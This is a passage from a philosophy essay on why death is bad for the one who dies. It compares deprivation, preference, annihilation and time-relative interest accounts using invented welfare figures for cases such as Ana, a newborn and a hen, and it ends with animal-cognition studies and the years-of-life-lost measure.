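On some views, pleasure has no value of its own, so a life can be better only by containing less suffering. Ajantaival calls views without independent goods minimalist. He defends them partly by comparing a completely untroubled life with one containing unbearable agony and a great deal of bliss. If pleasure can always make up for pain, enough bliss would make the second life better, which he finds implausible. He also argues that we find no true opposite of suffering when we introspect, and that we may mistake relief from boredom or discomfort for something good in itself.

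If only suffering matters, Ana's death was better for her than living to 80, because it spared her 15 units of pain and the 55 units of pleasure she missed are irrelevant. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, on which people fare well to the extent that they are free from cravings to change their present experience, leads to a similar result. According to Ajantaival, dreamless sleep and non-consciousness are both optimal states on this view. On either view, a painless death could never harm its victim directly, because it cannot add to their suffering or cravings.

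Critics say that negative utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should minimise suffering, implies that we should kill people. Vinding (2015), in *The Harm of Death*, replies that the theory gives us as strong reasons to oppose death as any other moral theory. Dying is usually painful, he argues, and attempts to cause a painless death can go badly wrong and leave survivors disabled. The dead person's family and friends grieve. Society loses someone who might have helped to relieve suffering, and a campaign of killing would cause violence and chaos. Vinding adds that humanity may be able to prevent suffering far into the future, but only if people cooperate.

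These are good reasons not to kill people in the real world, and Vinding is right that painless deaths are rare. But he grants that being dead does not harm the dead person, and all the harms he lists are either painful for the victim or fall on others. Ana's case excludes all of these harms, so if she would have done nothing to reduce anyone else's suffering, the theory still implies that her death was an improvement.

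His reply also leaves some ordinary choices unexplained. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two strangers, neither of whom would affect anyone else's suffering. If saved, the first would live for another week and the second for fifty mostly happy years. Most people would save the second. If only suffering counts, the doctor should save the first, who has less pain ahead, and would do better still to let both die painlessly.

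Not all minimalist views have this result. On Fehige's antifrustrationism, thwarted preferences are bad and fulfilled ones add nothing. Singer once made a similar point by comparing creating a preference to taking on a debt. Ajantaival points out that such views can count an early death as a harm, because a death can thwart preferences without anyone feeling it. Ana's death thwarts the desires she had at 30, which total 16 units. If she had lived, she would have fulfilled those desires but failed to fulfil some later ones. On this view, her death harmed her by 10 units if the later failures would have totalled 6, but benefited her by 4 if they would have totalled 20, even if she would have got what she wanted for most of the fifty years.

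## Deciding whether to count anything for the death itself

Hedonists and preference theorists can both work out what Ana lost without counting her death as a separate harm. Some philosophers think it is also bad in itself for Ana that her life is over, or that she no longer exists, even if the missing years would have held nothing she would have enjoyed or wanted.

### Rubio's four options

Rubio, following Christine Korsgaard, separates two distinctions that people often treat as one when they contrast intrinsic with extrinsic badness. A *final* bad matters for its own sake, while an *instrumental* bad matters because of what it causes or prevents. In Rubio's narrower sense, badness is *intrinsic* if it depends only on what the bad thing is like, and *extrinsic* if it depends on the thing's relations to anything else. A letter from a dead friend might be valuable for its own sake, but only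 because of who wrote it, so its value would be final and extrinsic.

| | Instrumental | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | Death is bad because it prevents good years | Death is bad for its own sake, but only because of its place in a life or in time |
| Intrinsic | Death leads to something bad through its own nature alone | Death is bad for its own sake and through its own nature alone |

Rubio argues that none of the four gives a harm serious enough to justify the way people treat death. He does find harms in death, but only ordinary ones.

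The deprivation account belongs in the first box. Rubio objects that it makes death an opportunity cost, like missing a concert to go to an exhibition. He compares the epidemic in the remote village with three other events. Some card sharps with a 90 per cent chance of winning millions from a casino lose, and go on to live middling lives. A pension fund makes a bad investment and has to cut its payments by a fifteenth. Hackers shut down a dating website for a day, and many people who would have met a partner never find one. Rubio stipulates that the victims of each event lose the same total amount of good, yet if we could prevent only one, we would prevent the epidemic. Draper's point about probability does not explain the difference, because the card sharps and the pensioners reasonably expected the goods they missed. Rubio expects the same problem for any account on which death is bad because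 of its effects, since some other event could have equally bad effects without killing anyone.

Defenders of the deprivation account can reply that the totals leave out how the losses are distributed. Suppose 100 villagers lose 20 units each and 20,000 pensioners lose 0.1 units each. Both groups lose 2,000 units, but anyone who thinks large losses matter more than small ones will save the villagers, without adding anything for death itself. A comparison involving one person avoids this complication. Suppose Ana has 0.8 units a year until she is 30. She then either dies, losing 50 more years at that level, or lives to 80 at that level when she could have had 1.6 units a year. She loses 40 units either way, and dying still seems much worse. But her lifetime total is 24 units if she dies and 64 if she lives, so dying may seem worse because it leaves her with less over her whole life.

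Rubio also cites psychological research on "sacred values", which people resist trading for ordinary goods. Life is one of them, so he predicts that people will consistently rank deaths as worse than other losses. This evidence could equally count against him, because people who resist such trades would rank the epidemic worst whether or not death involves a further harm.

One reason to call death's badness intrinsic is that people seem to avoid death for its own sake, as they avoid pain. They will put up with considerable pain to escape it, and it is hard to pay someone to die unless the money goes to somebody else. Rubio tests the idea by asking what properties a death would keep if nothing else existed. His own shape, for example, is intrinsic because he would still be more or less straight when lying down if he were the only thing in the world. A death is the later end of a life, and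 Rubio assumes that the earlier end, birth, is not a harm. The difference between them depends on the direction of time. On one theory, time has a direction because the universe began in a state of low entropy, which roughly means it was highly ordered. If a death were all that existed, there would be no such history, so Rubio concludes that death's badness cannot be intrinsic, whether final or instrumental.

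One could reject this argument by treating the direction of time as a basic fact that does not depend on entropy. The test may also be too strict. Pain is Rubio's model of an intrinsic harm, but if being in pain requires a brain in which causes come before effects, pain also depends on the direction of time.

Defenders can also say that death is bad for its own sake without claiming that its badness is intrinsic in this sense. Rubio considers this the most challenging view for an Epicurean. He makes two objections and admits that neither is conclusive alone. First, death has no duration or intensity, so it is a mystery why dying young should be worse than dying old with one's projects complete. Second, if death is bad partly because of the direction of time, it would not have been harmful had the universe begun with much higher entropy, which is a strange thing to believe.

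The first objection works only against someone who thinks all of death's badness is of this kind, because someone who also counts lost years can use them to explain why early deaths are worse. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Rubio himself says that without a direction of time there would be no deaths at all. His arguments don't rule out an extra harm, but anyone who believes in one still has to say what it is.

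### The good of being alive

One candidate comes from a passage that Nagel added to a later version of his 1970 essay. If we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, he writes, what remains is "emphatically positive". In his view, experience itself supplies this additional value. Suppose it is worth 0.1 units a year on top of the pleasures and pains already counted. Ana then loses another 5 units, for a total of 45. The infirm old man with five years ahead of him at −0.2 units each would still be better off dying, but by half a unit instead of one.

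This proposal makes every year of conscious life more valuable, but it does not make death bad for its own sake. An evaluator who accepts it should therefore assign more value to each year lost and add nothing for the death itself.

It is hard to tell whether bare experience has this value. Many people would happily sleep through a long flight, which suggests that they do not value consciousness much when little is happening. But flights are perhaps slightly worse than neutral, which could also explain the preference.

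Nagel suspects that the deprivation account leaves something out. In an example he takes from Nozick, people develop from spores that have existed indefinitely. Normally a spore hatches no more than a hundred years before its permanent end, but then someone discovers how to hatch spores early, giving people thousands of years of life. Those who hatched late might regret the years they missed, but Nagel thinks this regret would differ from what many people feel about death. He concludes that lost possibilities do not fully explain our reaction to "the future prospect of permanent nothingness", and suspects that the explanation lies in our different attitudes to the past and the future. If he is right, the example is further evidence of the bias toward the future, which should not affect the score of a whole life.

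### Frances Kamm on life being all over

*Almost Over* (2024), a review in *Mind* of the philosopher Frances Kamm's book of the same name, describes four kinds of factor that she thinks make a death bad. One is deprivation. The others are how little good life the person has had, the fact that everything is now over, and what she calls insult factors, such as losing goods one already possessed.

Kamm thinks it is worse to die at 20 than at 50, even if the younger person would have had only five more good years and the older one twenty. At 0.8 units a year, the younger person has had 16 units and loses 4, while the older has had 40 and loses 16. The reviewer in *Mind* suggests that the younger person may simply have had a worse life, and that our belief that we should save him may distort our judgement of the harm. If rescue would give the younger person only one more day, we should save the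 older one. Kamm's view doesn't affect whether Ana would do better to live on, because any further good years would add to the good life she has had.

Kamm describes Limbo Man to show that it matters when a person's life is all over. As Timmerman (2021) explains in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, Limbo Man would like to put off a fixed quantity of good life by going into a coma and waking later to enjoy it. Suppose Ana has exactly one good year left. She can live it now and die at 31, or spend a century in a coma, then live the same year and die. Her lifetime total is 24.8 units either way, so the deprivation account gives her no reason to choose the coma. Kamm thinks she could still rationally prefer the coma because it would postpone everything being over.

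Timmerman doubts that this preference is rational when both options are equally good. He suspects that people who share it are imagining a further benefit, such as living to see a child graduate. A review of Kamm's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews removes such benefits by supposing that all activity on earth stops for the century. Limbo Man then wakes to exactly the year he would otherwise have had, without detecting the delay. The reviewer sees no reason to want this. The example seems to remove most of the coma's appeal, since Ana would gain only a later date of death.

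The insult factors are meant to explain why dying early seems worse than being born late. Unlike the time before birth, death happens to an existing person and destroys them. It takes away a life they already had, involves a decline from a good state, and ends all hope of a good future. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this criticism of the deprivation account has some merit but finds Kamm's version perhaps needlessly complicated.

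### David Benatar on annihilation

The philosopher David Benatar argues that it is better never to come into existence, and his critics ask why he does not therefore think that people should end their lives at once. Part of his answer is that dying may be worse for them than going on living. This gives him a special reason to look for a harm in death beyond the loss of future goods. According to Timmerman, Benatar accepts that death is bad because of the goods it prevents, but thinks it is also bad because it annihilates the person, who has an interest in continuing to exist as well as in future goods. This would make death bad even for people with nothing good ahead of them. It would also explain why a late birth seems less bad than an early death, since being born late annihilates nobody.

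Timmerman tests this view by asking how much suffering is worth enduring to avoid annihilation. In his example, Diego is dying of abdominal cancer and has only pain ahead of him. He can die painlessly now, or he can suffer for a time and then exist for ever at a welfare level of zero, for example in a coma or with experiences that are neither good nor bad. Timmerman stipulates that the pain would be very slightly less bad than annihilation. Benatar's view then implies that Diego should choose the pain, but Timmerman thinks that choice would be a mistake.

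Nagel could reply that endless neutral experience would be worth something to Diego, but that does not help with the coma. Benatar says that the irreversible end of consciousness annihilates a conscious being, so he might count an eternal coma as annihilation. Timmerman answers that this coma is reversible. But if nobody ever wakes Diego, it is hard to see why reversibility should matter to him, or why he should suffer to obtain it.

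Benatar also thinks that annihilation is less bad if it comes later. If postponing it for a week is worth a millisecond of intense pain, and Diego accepts this trade every week, he will eventually suffer an infinite amount of pain, which Timmerman finds absurd. This argument is less persuasive than the first. Someone who accepted a millisecond of pain each week for a pleasant evening would also suffer an infinite amount over an endless life, and that seems a good trade. Diego's trade is bad only if the delay is worth nothing, which is the point in dispute.

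If annihilation is instead equally bad whenever it happens, Timmerman points out that its badness gives people no reason to go on living, since they can only delay it. Subtracting lifetime totals gives the same result. If annihilation always counts as −10, Ana's life to 30 scores 14 and her life to 80 scores 54, so the difference is still 40. An extra harm can affect that comparison only if it shrinks when death comes later. Timmerman finds such shrinking puzzling, because a broken arm is just as bad in fifty years as it is tomorrow. Limbo Man's preference is therefore important evidence for Benatar, as it is for Kamm.

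Benatar could also say that annihilation is bad, but less bad than any amount of pain. Diego could then choose to die, but annihilation would be less bad than a pinprick, so its badness could not explain why death is a serious harm to people with no good future. Benatar also can't say that pain and annihilation are impossible to compare, because an eternity of agony is clearly worse than ceasing to exist. He might say that only some amounts of pain are clearly worse than annihilation, but Timmerman thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary.

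### Four comparisons

Ordinary deaths involve the loss of good years, which makes it hard to judge whether they involve any other harm. The following comparisons remove most or all of that loss.

| What happens | If there is no extra harm | If there is an extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana dies tonight instead of falling into a coma and dying in 50 years without waking | The two are equally bad | Dying tonight is worse if the harm is the end of the organism, but not if it is the end of conscious life |
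| Trevor dies one second before he would certainly have died anyway | He loses almost nothing | His death is still bad, though hardly worse than dying a second later |
| Ana dies when her next 50 years would have added up to zero | She loses nothing | Her death is bad for her |
| Diego dies instead of living on in unrelieved pain | His death benefits him | It benefits him less, or harms him if the extra harm is worse than the pain |

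Nagel's claim that almost everyone would be indifferent between immediate death and the coma is a good reason to give the organism's survival no value. But it does not count against Benatar, who can say that both death and the coma would annihilate Ana as a conscious being.

Trevor's case resembles the cavalry officer's. Two assassins shoot him at the same moment, and if the first had not fired, the second's shot would have killed him one second later. Benatar thinks his view has the advantage of implying that Trevor's death is bad. Timmerman replies that the two shots together harmed Trevor, because he would have had a long and happy life if neither assassin had fired. Parfit first proposed the idea of combined harm, and Timmerman credits Feit with its best defence. If Trevor could choose only which assassin killed him, he would have very little reason to prefer the second.

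Ana's next fifty years could add nothing to her welfare, either because her pleasures and pains cancel out or because she feels nothing good or bad. McClure argues that death is no worse than living on for someone whose remaining life would add nothing to their welfare. He also imagines someone who dies for an instant and then resumes a good life, and he doubts that the annihilation was bad for them. Kamm could answer that it was not all over for someone who came back.

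People may still feel that Ana should choose the fifty years, especially if those years contain joys as well as pains. This is probably because they imagine that she would also finish a book or see her friends' children grow up, which a preference theorist has already counted. If we assume that these gains and losses cancel out too, it is harder to say why she should want to go on.

McClure explains the appeal of Benatar's view by comparing a person with Picasso's *Guernica*. Destroying the painting is bad because certain goods depend on its existence. Similarly, when death is bad, annihilation guarantees that the person will miss a better future. On this explanation, people mistake annihilation, which guarantees the loss, for an additional loss.

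Benatar thinks Diego can appropriately welcome death while deeply regretting that annihilation is his only escape from suffering. Timmerman agrees about the regret but explains it without counting annihilation as an extra harm. Diego would have been far better off if he had never become ill, and he can regret missing that life even though dying is now the best thing for him.

Timmerman adds that regret is a poor measure of harm. In his example, Suzy has a heart defect that will kill her within a month. Her naïve friend Ned wants to make her death less bad for her, so he hires someone to torture her for the rest of her life if she recovers. Her death is no longer bad for her, because the most likely alternative is torture. But Ned has given her no reason to regret it less. Timmerman suggests that what people should regret depends partly on how good a life they could reasonably have expected,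 though he is unsure how confident he is in this principle.

### The worth of a person

Another proposal, associated with Immanuel Kant, is that persons have a worth that does not depend on how well their lives go. David Velleman uses it to argue against choosing death even for someone's own benefit. According to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he thinks it can be good that a person's life continues even when it is no longer good for that person. As *Almost Over* describes the dispute, Velleman holds that choosing to end a person's life fails to respect their value, and Kamm replies that this assumes respecting people means trying to keep them in existence. We value works of art, for example, but may destroy one to save human lives or even other works of art. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reviewer adds that life might have intrinsic value only in some conditions.

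Even if Velleman is right, this worth is separate from what is good for Ana. An evaluator could include it in the score of a whole history, but it would not add to her loss of 40 units.

### Counting the same loss twice

Timmerman notes that the deprivation account could include Benatar's extra harm. If existing is itself good for Ana, her death deprives her of that good too. Benatar recognises this and thinks it doesn't matter whether we call the loss of her life a further deprivation or a separate harm. But an evaluator should not count it as both. If each of Ana's fifty missing years already includes 0.1 units for being alive, deducting 5 more units because she no longer exists counts her existence twice.

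An interest in continuing to exist raises a similar problem. If it is Ana's desire to go on living, the preference account may already include it. Benatar could mean an interest that people have whether or not they want to live, but then he needs other evidence that it exists. Diego's choice suggests it is weak or absent.

Several of Kamm's insult factors also overlap with losses already on the list. Taking away the life that Ana had means taking away the rest of it, which is already counted as missing years. The preference account already counts the end of her hopes, because it leaves her desires unfulfilled. Her decline from a good state would be a new loss only if the dead have a welfare level for her to decline to. The remaining factor is the destruction of the person, which is also what Benatar proposes to count.

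The charge of double counting does not apply to Limbo Man, because both his options contain the same goods. If postponing the end matters, it matters in addition to everything a hedonist counts. But Timmerman reports that Kamm suggests treating the extra time as a tie-breaker, and an advantage that only breaks ties cannot explain much of why Ana's death is bad.

### Whether the feeling is really about wrongness

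Some of what people feel about death may be a response to the wrongness of killing. Velleman's argument, like McMahan's point about respect for persons, is about how we should treat one another. That response could distort our judgement about Trevor, since two people murder him. If instead two blood clots would each have killed him, one second apart, his death would still be a great misfortune, but nothing in the example would suggest a further harm.

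The wrongness of killing cannot explain every such feeling, because nobody kills Rubio's villagers, and in the standard case nobody kills Ana. People who think her death is bad in some further way are therefore not necessarily confusing harm with murder. But she would have had fifty good years, and it is hard to ignore them while asking whether anything else was bad for her.

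## Adjusting for animals, infants and others who cannot foresee their deaths

The newborn and the hen had no plans that death could interrupt, and neither could imagine the years it would miss. Many people conclude that their deaths matter less than Ana's, or do not harm them at all. The thought that "it can't know what it is losing" can mean several things, and theories of why death is bad differ on which of them matters.

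### Four things a being may lack

A being may die without experiencing its death, as Ana did. It may lack a concept of death, and so not understand that a companion has died or that it will die too. A small child can look forward to a birthday without understanding that death is permanent. A being may also have no conception of its own future, or no desires about it. Tomas, the depressed man, could picture his future but wanted nothing from it.

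| Account | What a victim needs if death is to harm it |
|---|---|
| Epicurus's experience requirement | Experience of the death, or at least the possibility of it |
| Present preferences | Desires about the future that death thwarts |
| Peter Singer's early view | A conception of its own future, and so the ability to want to live on |
| Deprivation account | None of the four |
| Time-relative interest account | None of the four, but foresight and desires make the loss larger |

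None of these accounts requires the individual to have a concept of death. If a child wants to see the snow next winter, death would thwart that desire whether or not the child knows that people die.

McMahan distinguishes a narrow experience requirement from a wide one. On the narrow version, an event can be bad for individuals only if they experience it as bad. On the wide version, it can be bad for them only if it makes a difference to their conscious experience. The hen's death meets the wide requirement because it ends her experiences, but it does not meet the narrow one.

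### Interests in a future one cannot imagine

In 1979 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that only a self-conscious being can have a personal interest in continuing to live. He thought this interest depends on wanting to go on living, which a being can do only if it can think of itself as having a future. If a hen cannot think of herself this way, she has no such interest. Singer thought killing her would still do harm by reducing the amount of happiness in the world, but that creating another happy hen could make up for this.

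McMahan replies that the missing goods would have occurred in the animal's own life, so losing them is a misfortune for the animal and not just for the world. He also argues from Singer's own claim that any conscious being has an interest in experiencing as much pleasure as possible. The hen cannot experience more pleasure unless she lives, so she seems to have an interest in living.

Singer could answer that the hen's interest in pleasure is only conditional, like Ana's wish for a dentist. But this answer has odd results for infants. A newborn may want someone to hold it, and McMahan allows that this might count as a categorical desire. If only categorical desires matter, death is bad for the newborn while it is awake but harmless once it falls asleep. A dog may also have as many desires about the next few minutes as a newborn, so their deaths would be about equally bad. McMahan thinks death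 is clearly worse for the infant than for the dog.

The deprivation account avoids these results, but it makes the newborn's death worse than Ana's.

### Multiplying future goods by psychological ties

McMahan's solution starts from an imaginary operation Parfit described. A surgeon divides a dying man's brain and puts one half into the body of each of his identical brothers, whose own cerebral hemispheres have been destroyed. Either half alone would be enough for the man to survive. He cannot be two people, so Parfit concluded that he ceases to exist, but also that he keeps most of what matters in survival. What matters, then, is having the psychological relations to a future person that we normally have to our later selves, whether or not we are the same person.

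Unlike personal identity, the relations that matter in survival can be strong or weak. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, says they include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier wish, and keeping a belief or character trait. Overlapping chains of such links also count, as does the mere continuity of consciousness in one brain. He differs from Parfit in requiring the same functioning brain tissue to support the earlier and later states. An exact replica of Ana would therefore not give her what matters in survival.

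On the time-relative interest account, the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and on how closely they are tied to the self who would enjoy it. McMahan gives no formula, but the simplest is to multiply:

*loss at death = sum of (each future good × strength of the tie to the later self)*

Suppose Ana's ties to her later self would have weakened steadily, from 1.0 at 30 to 0.8 at 80. Her average factor is then 0.9. The factors for the newborn and the hen are also invented averages:

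| Who dies | Welfare in the missing years | Average tie | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| The newborn | 64 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| The hen | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Without the discount, the newborn's death is the worst of the three, but with it, Ana's is more than eleven times as bad as the newborn's. The order of the human deaths does not depend on the exact figures, because the newborn's factor would have to exceed 0.56 to reverse it.

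The worst age to die depends on how quickly the ties develop. Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, uses "gradualist" for any view on which death becomes worse as the mind develops early in life. He thinks five-year-olds already have a substantial interest in their futures, because they have lasting memories, close friendships and sometimes lifelong interests. If we give a five-year-old a factor of 0.8 and 75 more years at 0.8 units each, the loss is 48 units, which is worse than Ana's.

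### Reasons for the discount

McMahan discounts mainly because doing so fits what most people believe about these deaths. He admits that this argument risks being circular, since his account is supposed to justify those beliefs. He supports them with evidence about miscarriage. Many people think that we begin to exist at conception, yet society spends little on preventing the very large number of embryonic and foetal deaths. Millum cites official figures of about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths in the United States in 2008, compared with 2.5 million other deaths. He argues that people would demand far more research if they believed that a foetus lost more than a young adult.

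Bradley suggests that a foetus might suffer a great harm that matters less morally because the foetus has a lower moral status. Millum replies that people seem to think the harm to the foetus is small, rather than enormous but permissible to ignore. But the low spending on preventing miscarriage could have other explanations. Many early miscarriages result from chromosomal abnormalities that doctors cannot correct, so preventing the death might not have given the foetus a long and healthy life.

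In his other argument, which does not rely on common opinion about infants, McMahan imagines a creature that has very pleasant experiences but remembers nothing for more than an instant. It has no plans, character or idea of a future. If it died and a similar creature began to have similar experiences, it is hard to see what the first one would have lost. A strict hedonist will answer that it would have lost all its future pleasure. But the example makes it plausible that a future can belong to someone and still matter little to them now.

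### People who are glad that someone saved them

Suppose a doctor saves the newborn, who becomes a happy woman of 40. She is glad to be alive and may think the doctor gave her 64 units, not 3.2. Someone who used the discount when deciding whether to save her seems to have greatly underestimated the benefit.

The problem is worse in McMahan's case of a day-old infant. A doctor can save the infant, who will then die of the same condition at 35. At 0.8 units a year, the infant gains 28 units, and multiplying by a factor of 0.05 reduces its interest in gaining them to 1.4. But if it dies at 35 when it could otherwise have lived to 80, it loses about 32 units after discounting, so saving it replaces a small harm with a much larger one.

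Millum reports that McMahan still thinks the doctor should save the infant, because its present interest, though weak, favours living, and dying now would not better serve any interest it would have later. This is a good answer, but it means that an evaluator cannot just add up the badness of deaths and choose the smallest total, and must also count the thirty-five good years.

Persson (2014), in *What makes death bad for us?*, criticises a version of the account that the philosopher David DeGrazia defends. According to DeGrazia (2015), in *A reply to critics of Creation Ethics*, Persson worries that the account would justify a woman's abortion if she had one, but would also justify continuing the pregnancy if she did that, because the full value of the child's life would later count. DeGrazia replies that, under the account, we always assess a death by the victim's ties when it occurs, no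 matter when we make the judgement. He also sees nothing wrong with a theory that permits either choice, since he doesn't think people must always maximise welfare.

This reply makes the judgement about a death consistent, but it leaves open how much the grown woman's gladness should count. A defender can say that she is glad because of interests she developed after the rescue. If the doctor had not saved her, nobody with those interests would have existed to be disappointed.

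Persson also asks whether the account would permit letting a newborn enjoy something pleasant that would kill it. DeGrazia doubts that the discount is steep enough for that. Even with the factor of 0.05, the newborn loses 3.2 units, the amount in four good years, and no ordinary pleasure could make up for that. But DeGrazia is less convincing about the cyclist Eddy Merckx. Persson thinks it might have been worse for Merckx to die in infancy than at the height of his career, and DeGrazia says the account could imply this because an infant loses many more years. With a factor of 0.05, however, an infant would have to lose 720 units to match Ana's 36, so DeGrazia's answer requires a much milder discount.

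### Injuries before birth

In *Paradoxes of Abortion and Prenatal Injury*, McMahan (2006) notes that many people think a pregnant woman's interests can justify abortion but not injuring the foetus. Yet if a foetus has only a weak interest in its future, a painless injury that makes the rest of its life worse might seem to harm it very little.

The obvious reply is that an aborted foetus never develops stronger interests, whereas an injured one grows into a person whose interests the injury frustrates. Millum similarly argues that we should measure the harm of an illness at each time it affects someone, not by their ties to the future when they first became ill.

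In the essay that sets out the account, McMahan says he once accepted this reply but now thinks it fails in many cases. He imagines a woman who ignores medical advice in pregnancy and has a daughter with spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Without the condition, the daughter would have had a better life, but it would have included hardly any of the people and projects she now cares about, such as her husband, her children and her work. As an adult she could reasonably be glad to have her actual life, so the injury may not have frustrated her interests on balance.

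McMahan still thinks the mother acted wrongly. He compares her choice with causing a less well-off person to exist instead of a different, better-off one. If an injury changes someone's life this thoroughly and reduces their lifetime welfare from 1,300 to 1,000, he considers it morally much like choosing an embryo that will have a life worth 1,000 over one that would have had a life worth 1,300. He concedes that most people think the injury is worse, because it makes a particular person's life worse than it would have been.

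That is a problem for the account, though a smaller one when the injury causes lasting pain, because the daughter would have an interest in avoiding pain whatever life she led. The undiscounted account does not have this problem, since it counts the missing 300 units as her loss.

Discounting deaths while giving illness full weight seems to create a paradox. Millum uses a factor of 0.25 for a newborn and supposes that a year with a certain disability is worth half a healthy year. Death at birth then counts as a loss of 80 × 0.25 = 20 healthy years, while eighty years of disability count as a loss of 40. These figures seem to imply that the child would be better off dead, although the disabled life is worth living. Millum replies that when we choose between death and disability for the same child, we should apply the factor to both. The disability then counts as a loss of 80 × 0.5 × 0.25 =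 10 years, so death is worse.

But if a hospital must choose between saving one newborn's life and preventing blindness in another who will live anyway, the discount applies only to the death. If blindness halves the value of each year, preventing it is worth 40 healthy years and saving the life is worth 20. Millum accepts this result, though he adds that concern for the worse off might still favour the child who would die. Many people will see this result as a reason to doubt the discount.

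### A disease that kills in thirty years

Broome argues that the account is inconsistent over time. A baby and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless a doctor treats it now, and the doctor can treat only one. Suppose the adult is 30 and both patients would otherwise live to 80 at 0.8 units a year. The disease would then cost the baby fifty years, worth 40 units, and the adult twenty years, worth 16. If the adult's ties weaken at the same rate as Ana's, the discounted losses are:

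| When we measure the ties | The baby's loss | The adult's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 × 0.05 = 2 | 16 × 0.84 = 13.4 |
| In thirty years | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 16 × 0.96 = 15.4 |

If the doctor goes by today's interests, she should treat the adult. But in thirty years she will wish she had treated the baby, and Broome says she should then reverse her decision if she can. Greaves has also objected that the account is inconsistent over time. In practice, a planner who followed present interests might pay for one treatment now and later pay again to undo its effects.

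Millum answers, as DeGrazia does, that we should measure a victim's ties at the time of death. The doctor should therefore treat the baby, who would otherwise die as a woman of 30 with a great deal to lose. This removes the inconsistency but has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose one newborn will die tonight and another will die at 30, and the doctor can save only one. The first loses 3.2 units after discounting and the second loses 36, so the doctor should save the second. But saving the first would give the two children a total of 64 + 24 = 88 units of life, while saving the second would give them only 64. A defender has to say that the newborn who dies tonight has only weak ties to the life it loses.

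### Severe amnesia

Adults can also have weak ties to their futures. Suppose Ruth is 50 and can no longer form new memories. She enjoys most days and would have had thirty more years at 0.6 units a year, or 18 units. If memory were the only tie that mattered and her factor fell to 0.05, death would harm her by 0.9 units, less than it would harm the newborn. Most people would find that very hard to believe.

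The account does not imply it, because Ruth keeps her character, beliefs, affections and memories of her first fifty years. If those ties give her a factor of 0.6, she loses 10.8 units. That is still less than someone with a working memory would lose from an equally good future, and her family may reasonably ask why. But she is very different from McMahan's imaginary creature, which had no lasting beliefs or character.

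Bernard Williams describes a more difficult case. In the next hour, someone will erase all your memories, beliefs, desires and character traits while your brain remains conscious, and then torture your body. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025), McMahan agrees that you should fear the torture, although only continuity of consciousness connects you to the victim. Elsewhere he says this connection seems to support much weaker concern, if any, about future benefits.

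Multiplying by a single factor cannot produce that difference. If the factor is 0.05, torture of −20 units should trouble you no more than an undiscounted pain of −1, but most people would fear it far more. If that fear is fully justified, the factor for pain must be much higher, and McMahan needs a reason to use a lower one for an equally immediate pleasure.

If the hen faced four years at −0.2 units instead of 0.2, the formula would give a painless death that spared it those years a value of only 0.08 units. An evaluator who finds that too low could count suffering in full when it happens, as Millum counts illness, and discount only the pleasures that death prevents.

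### What animals know about the future and about death

Experiments on planning provide some evidence about animals' ties to their later selves. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues tested western scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later. On different mornings, the researchers shut each bird in one of two rooms, one that always offered breakfast and one that never did. They then gave the birds nuts and access to both rooms in the evening, and the jays hid more nuts in the room where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment, the rooms served different breakfasts, and the jays tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis questioned whether this showed foresight, because a simpler tendency, such as spreading each kind of food around, might produce the same behaviour.

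Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested five bonobos and five orangutans in 2006. The apes learned to use a tool to get grapes from a device. The researchers then blocked the device, let the apes take tools from a mixture of suitable and useless ones, and sent the apes to another room for an hour. An ape could get the grapes only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back. The apes did this more often than expected by chance, and two of them also did it after a night's delay. Mathias Osvath later described a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo who collected stones before visitors arrived and threw them at the visitors hours later, but this was an observation of one animal, not a controlled test.

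Research on animals' understanding of death concerns a different ability. The philosopher Susana Monsó proposes a minimal concept of death, which an animal has if it understands that a dead individual no longer does what living ones do and that this is permanent. The animal need not know that all animals die, or that it will die itself. Monsó thinks this concept may be fairly common in nature, partly because predators have many opportunities to acquire it.

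The evidence on whether chimpanzees understand death is hard to interpret. In 2010 James Anderson and colleagues described video recordings of chimpanzees in a Scottish safari park when an old female died. The others inspected her body and moved her limbs, perhaps to check for signs of life, and her daughter stayed near her overnight. But wild chimpanzee mothers sometimes carry dead infants for weeks, which might mean that they do not understand that death is permanent, or that they understand but are unwilling to part with the body.

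An evaluator should not raise an animal's factor just because it has a concept of death. An ape could understand that its companion is dead without having any stronger tie to its own life next year. Planning is better evidence, but the delays in these experiments lasted hours, and the factor has to cover years. We also cannot infer a hen's abilities from a jay's. Lasting memories, preferences and relationships count too, even in an animal that never plans.

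The uncertainty makes little difference to the hen's ranking, because even with a factor of 1 she would lose 0.8 units, a quarter of the newborn's 3.2. It matters much more for long-lived animals. Suppose a chimpanzee would have had thirty more years at 0.5 units a year, or 15 units in total. Its loss would be 1.5 units with a factor of 0.1, about half the newborn's, but 9 units with a factor of 0.6, nearly three times the newborn's.

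## How health agencies and charities put numbers on deaths

Governments and charities have to divide limited money between programmes that save people of different ages, and between saving lives and improving them. To do this, they put a number on how bad each death is. The number depends on how they answer questions that philosophers still dispute, such as whether the newborn's death is worse than Ana's.

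### Years of life lost

The Global Burden of Disease study is an international project that estimates how much death and illness each disease causes. In its latest round, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), researchers report deaths partly as years of life lost:

*years of life lost = number of deaths × reference life expectancy at the age of death*

The reference life expectancy is the same for every country. Researchers take the lowest death rate observed at each age in any large population and calculate how long people would live if they faced those rates throughout their lives. In the 2019 round, this gave a newborn about 88.9 years and a 30-year-old another 59.2. These are the years counted as lost when someone dies at that age, so a newborn's death counted as one and a half times as bad as a death at 30.

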